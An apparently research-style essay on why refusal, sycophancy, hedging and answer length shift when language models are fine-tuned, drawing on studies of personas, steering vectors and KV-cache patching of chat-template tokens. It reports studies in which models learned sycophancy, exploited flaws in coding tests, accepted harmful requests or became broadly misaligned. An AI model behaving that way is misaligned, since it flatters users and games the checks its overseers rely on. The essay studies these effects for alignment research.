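In the persona selection model (Marks et al., 2026), pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training selects the assistant from among them. If a change to the model makes another character more likely, many behaviors can change together. For example, a shift from a polite assistant to a blunt expert could make answers shorter, less cautious and less agreeable.

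The LessWrong post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes a simple experiment on this idea. The experiment left the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base unchanged and trained steering vectors to make the model better at predicting conversations. The simplest version used one vector for each of the 36 layers, with 92,000 trainable parameters in total, while a larger version used three per layer. Training used between 100 and 20,000 conversations from a public post-training dataset.

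With the vectors added, the base model followed instructions, took turns and described itself as an AI assistant. A judge model scored it on 25 tasks for helpfulness, coherence, following instructions and ending its turn properly. Its scores approached those of the official chat version, but it often failed to stop and began writing the user's next message. One of the better versions usually completed six to eight exchanges before this happened.

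The experiment shows that a small change is enough to make a base model act like an assistant. But the vectors came from training on assistant conversations, so this was a restricted form of post-training. The base model may also have already learned the format from chat transcripts. The vectors were much smaller than the model's ordinary internal activity, which the author takes as a sign that official post-training works differently. The experiment did not score refusal, sycophancy or hedging.

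Other work suggests that the assistant character builds on helpful human characters already present in the base model. Steering base models along the Assistant Axis encourages characters such as consultants and coaches and discourages spiritual ones. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that post-training moves a model toward this part of the range of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there, which would explain why many perturbations can move it away.

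Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that the default assistant continues to influence a model when it plays other characters. In their tests on Qwen3-4B, neither a safety prompt nor a malicious prompt fully overrode the model's default behavior. After they fine-tuned the model to accept harmful requests without a system prompt, a safety prompt reduced acceptance from 100 to 26.2 percent, but the original model had accepted none. A malicious prompt made the original model accept only 76.1 percent.

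This proposal predicts that a behavior learned under a prompt close to the default character will spread more widely. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 versions of two chat models, using 15 system prompts and four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and exploiting flaws in coding tests. For each version, they measured:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

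A prompt's distance from the default character was measured by comparing the average internal activity that each produced on 10,000 web texts. Prompts farther from the default gave narrower results, with correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

They then changed this distance directly by training the model to answer web texts under a "playful" prompt as it would by default. When they later taught it sycophancy under the same prompt, narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points, so the sycophancy spread much more. Training the model to match other characters under that prompt also reduced narrowness, to between 11.3 and 14.0 points. Some of the effect may come from additional training of any kind, but matching the default character reduced narrowness most.

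A penalty that preserved the model's character also kept reinforcement learning from spreading bad behavior. With the penalty, the model exploited coding tests at most 0.2 percent of the time, down from 42–55 percent, and it kept its accuracy gains.

The inherited-character explanation is hard to disprove because almost any set of side effects could belong to some character. Researchers could test it fairly by measuring refusal, hedging and answer length while a model plays many characters, then fine-tuning the model on unrelated data. If fine-tuning works by changing the character, its side effects should match one of the recorded profiles better than a random combination of side effects would. Researchers would need to choose the likely character before seeing the results.

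### Shared tokens

Chat software wraps every conversation in the same text, called the chat template. It includes markers for the user's and assistant's turns, and often a default system prompt. Fine-tuning examples contain this text too. According to the Piggyback Hypothesis, proposed by Zhao and colleagues in June 2026, the model can attach a trained behavior to these shared tokens, so the behavior also appears in unrelated conversations.

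The hypothesis relies on how a transformer uses earlier text. At each attention layer, the model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, which later tokens use to retrieve information from that token. The model stores these vectors in its KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Researchers can therefore take the stored vectors from one model and have another model use them to generate the answer.

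*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) describes how the original study tested this. In models that had become misaligned, the researchers restored alignment by replacing the stored vectors for everything before the user's message with those from the model before fine-tuning. The same replacement brought back long answers in a model trained to give terse ones. A training penalty that kept the template's keys and values close to their original state also reduced the unwanted spread.

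Loos and Eberle extended the test to 12 kinds of fine-tuning in three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They moved the stored vectors in both directions between the original and fine-tuned models. If the stored vectors carry a behavior, it should appear in the original model when it receives the fine-tuned model's vectors, and disappear from the fine-tuned model when it receives the original's.

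Refusing every request, answering in German, sycophancy and emergent misalignment largely followed this pattern. For example, after training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2 percent of the time. The original model never did, but it gave them 4.8 percent of the time when it was given the fine-tuned model's vectors for the prompt and the answer so far. New skills, such as extracting records as JSON or converting spelling to pronunciation, mostly did not transfer.

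A few token positions accounted for most of the effect, particularly template tokens and the last token before the answer. These tokens were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can act like a learned steering vector applied at these tokens. Fine-tuning and activation steering would then have similar side effects, even though only fine-tuning changes the weights.

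The main experiments used LoRA, a method that trains small extra matrices, at a single learning rate. When the learning rate was higher or all the weights were trained, the fine-tuned models seemed to depend less on the stored vectors. Sycophancy also depended partly on the answer's own tokens. Most of the 12 tasks taught the tested behavior directly, so the results show how a trained behavior is transmitted within the model, but not whether unrelated training would change refusal.

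Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments with system prompts. They restored the original model's internal activity at different parts of the prompt. For behaviors that spread widely, this had more effect at the markers that open the assistant's turn, and for narrow behaviors it had more effect at the system prompt.

Distinctive text in the training examples can keep a behavior from spreading. In the LessWrong post *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment*, obvious hints that the training questions belonged to a narrow domain reduced misalignment elsewhere, although the models still behaved badly within that domain. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* warns that a fixed system prompt or repeated formatting can have the same effect. A model may tie the behavior to whatever text stays constant in training, in which case the behavior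 would spread to ordinary chats only if they also contain that text.

*Any-Depth Alignment* found that the markers that open the assistant's turn carry a strong signal of harm, which could make refusal especially sensitive. But German answers transferred through the stored vectors at least as clearly as sycophancy did, so shared tokens are no reason to expect the same four behaviors to change first. One test would be to fine-tune a model on harmless data, then ask it the same questions in a different chat format. If refusal returned while the new skill remained, the shared tokens would probably have caused the loss of refusal.

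### Elaboration, hedging and combinations

Thin margins can explain why elaboration is sensitive if a model has some chance of stopping after each sentence. If that chance is 10 percent, the average answer is ten sentences long. Lowering the log-odds of stopping by only 0.5 reduces the chance to 6.3 percent and raises the average to about 16 sentences. Hedging could be sensitive for the same reason if including or omitting "probably" is a close choice in each claim.

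Shallow training, which mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, explains far fewer of these behaviors. It could explain changes to a disclaimer at the start of an answer, but not to examples or warnings added at the end. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives some reason to expect wider effects, because it finds that safety training also partly changes preferences about style and structure. Those preferences could be easy to disturb too, but the explanation would then no longer depend on the first few tokens.

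The little-data explanation applies to anything a model learned in post-training, including caveats and long explanations. The inherited-character explanation covers the same behaviors and also allows them to change in either direction, since one character may be cautious and brief and another confident and talkative. The shared-token explanation has direct evidence on length, from the terse model that began to write long answers again, but the experiments did not measure hedging.

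Several of these explanations can be true together. Thin margins determine how much a given internal shift changes the refusal rate, whatever caused the shift. The shared-token and shallow-training explanations are closely linked, because the last template token comes immediately before the answer's first word. If fine-tuning changes the model's activity at that token, it can change how the answer begins and therefore the rest of the answer.

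The model may also store much of its default character in shared tokens, as Zhao and colleagues suggest. Training might therefore change that character rather than teach the model a separate rule for each subject, because general solutions to bad-advice training fit the data more efficiently than narrow ones.

These behaviors may be sensitive because post-training instilled them with little data, or because the model can shift between characters it inherited from pretraining. In the first case, a disturbed model should become more like its base version. In the second, it can move toward behavior that neither the base model nor the assistant normally shows. Researchers could test this by running several unrelated fine-tunes and comparing the resulting models with the base model and the original assistant on the same chat prompts, scoring refusal, hedging and answer length.
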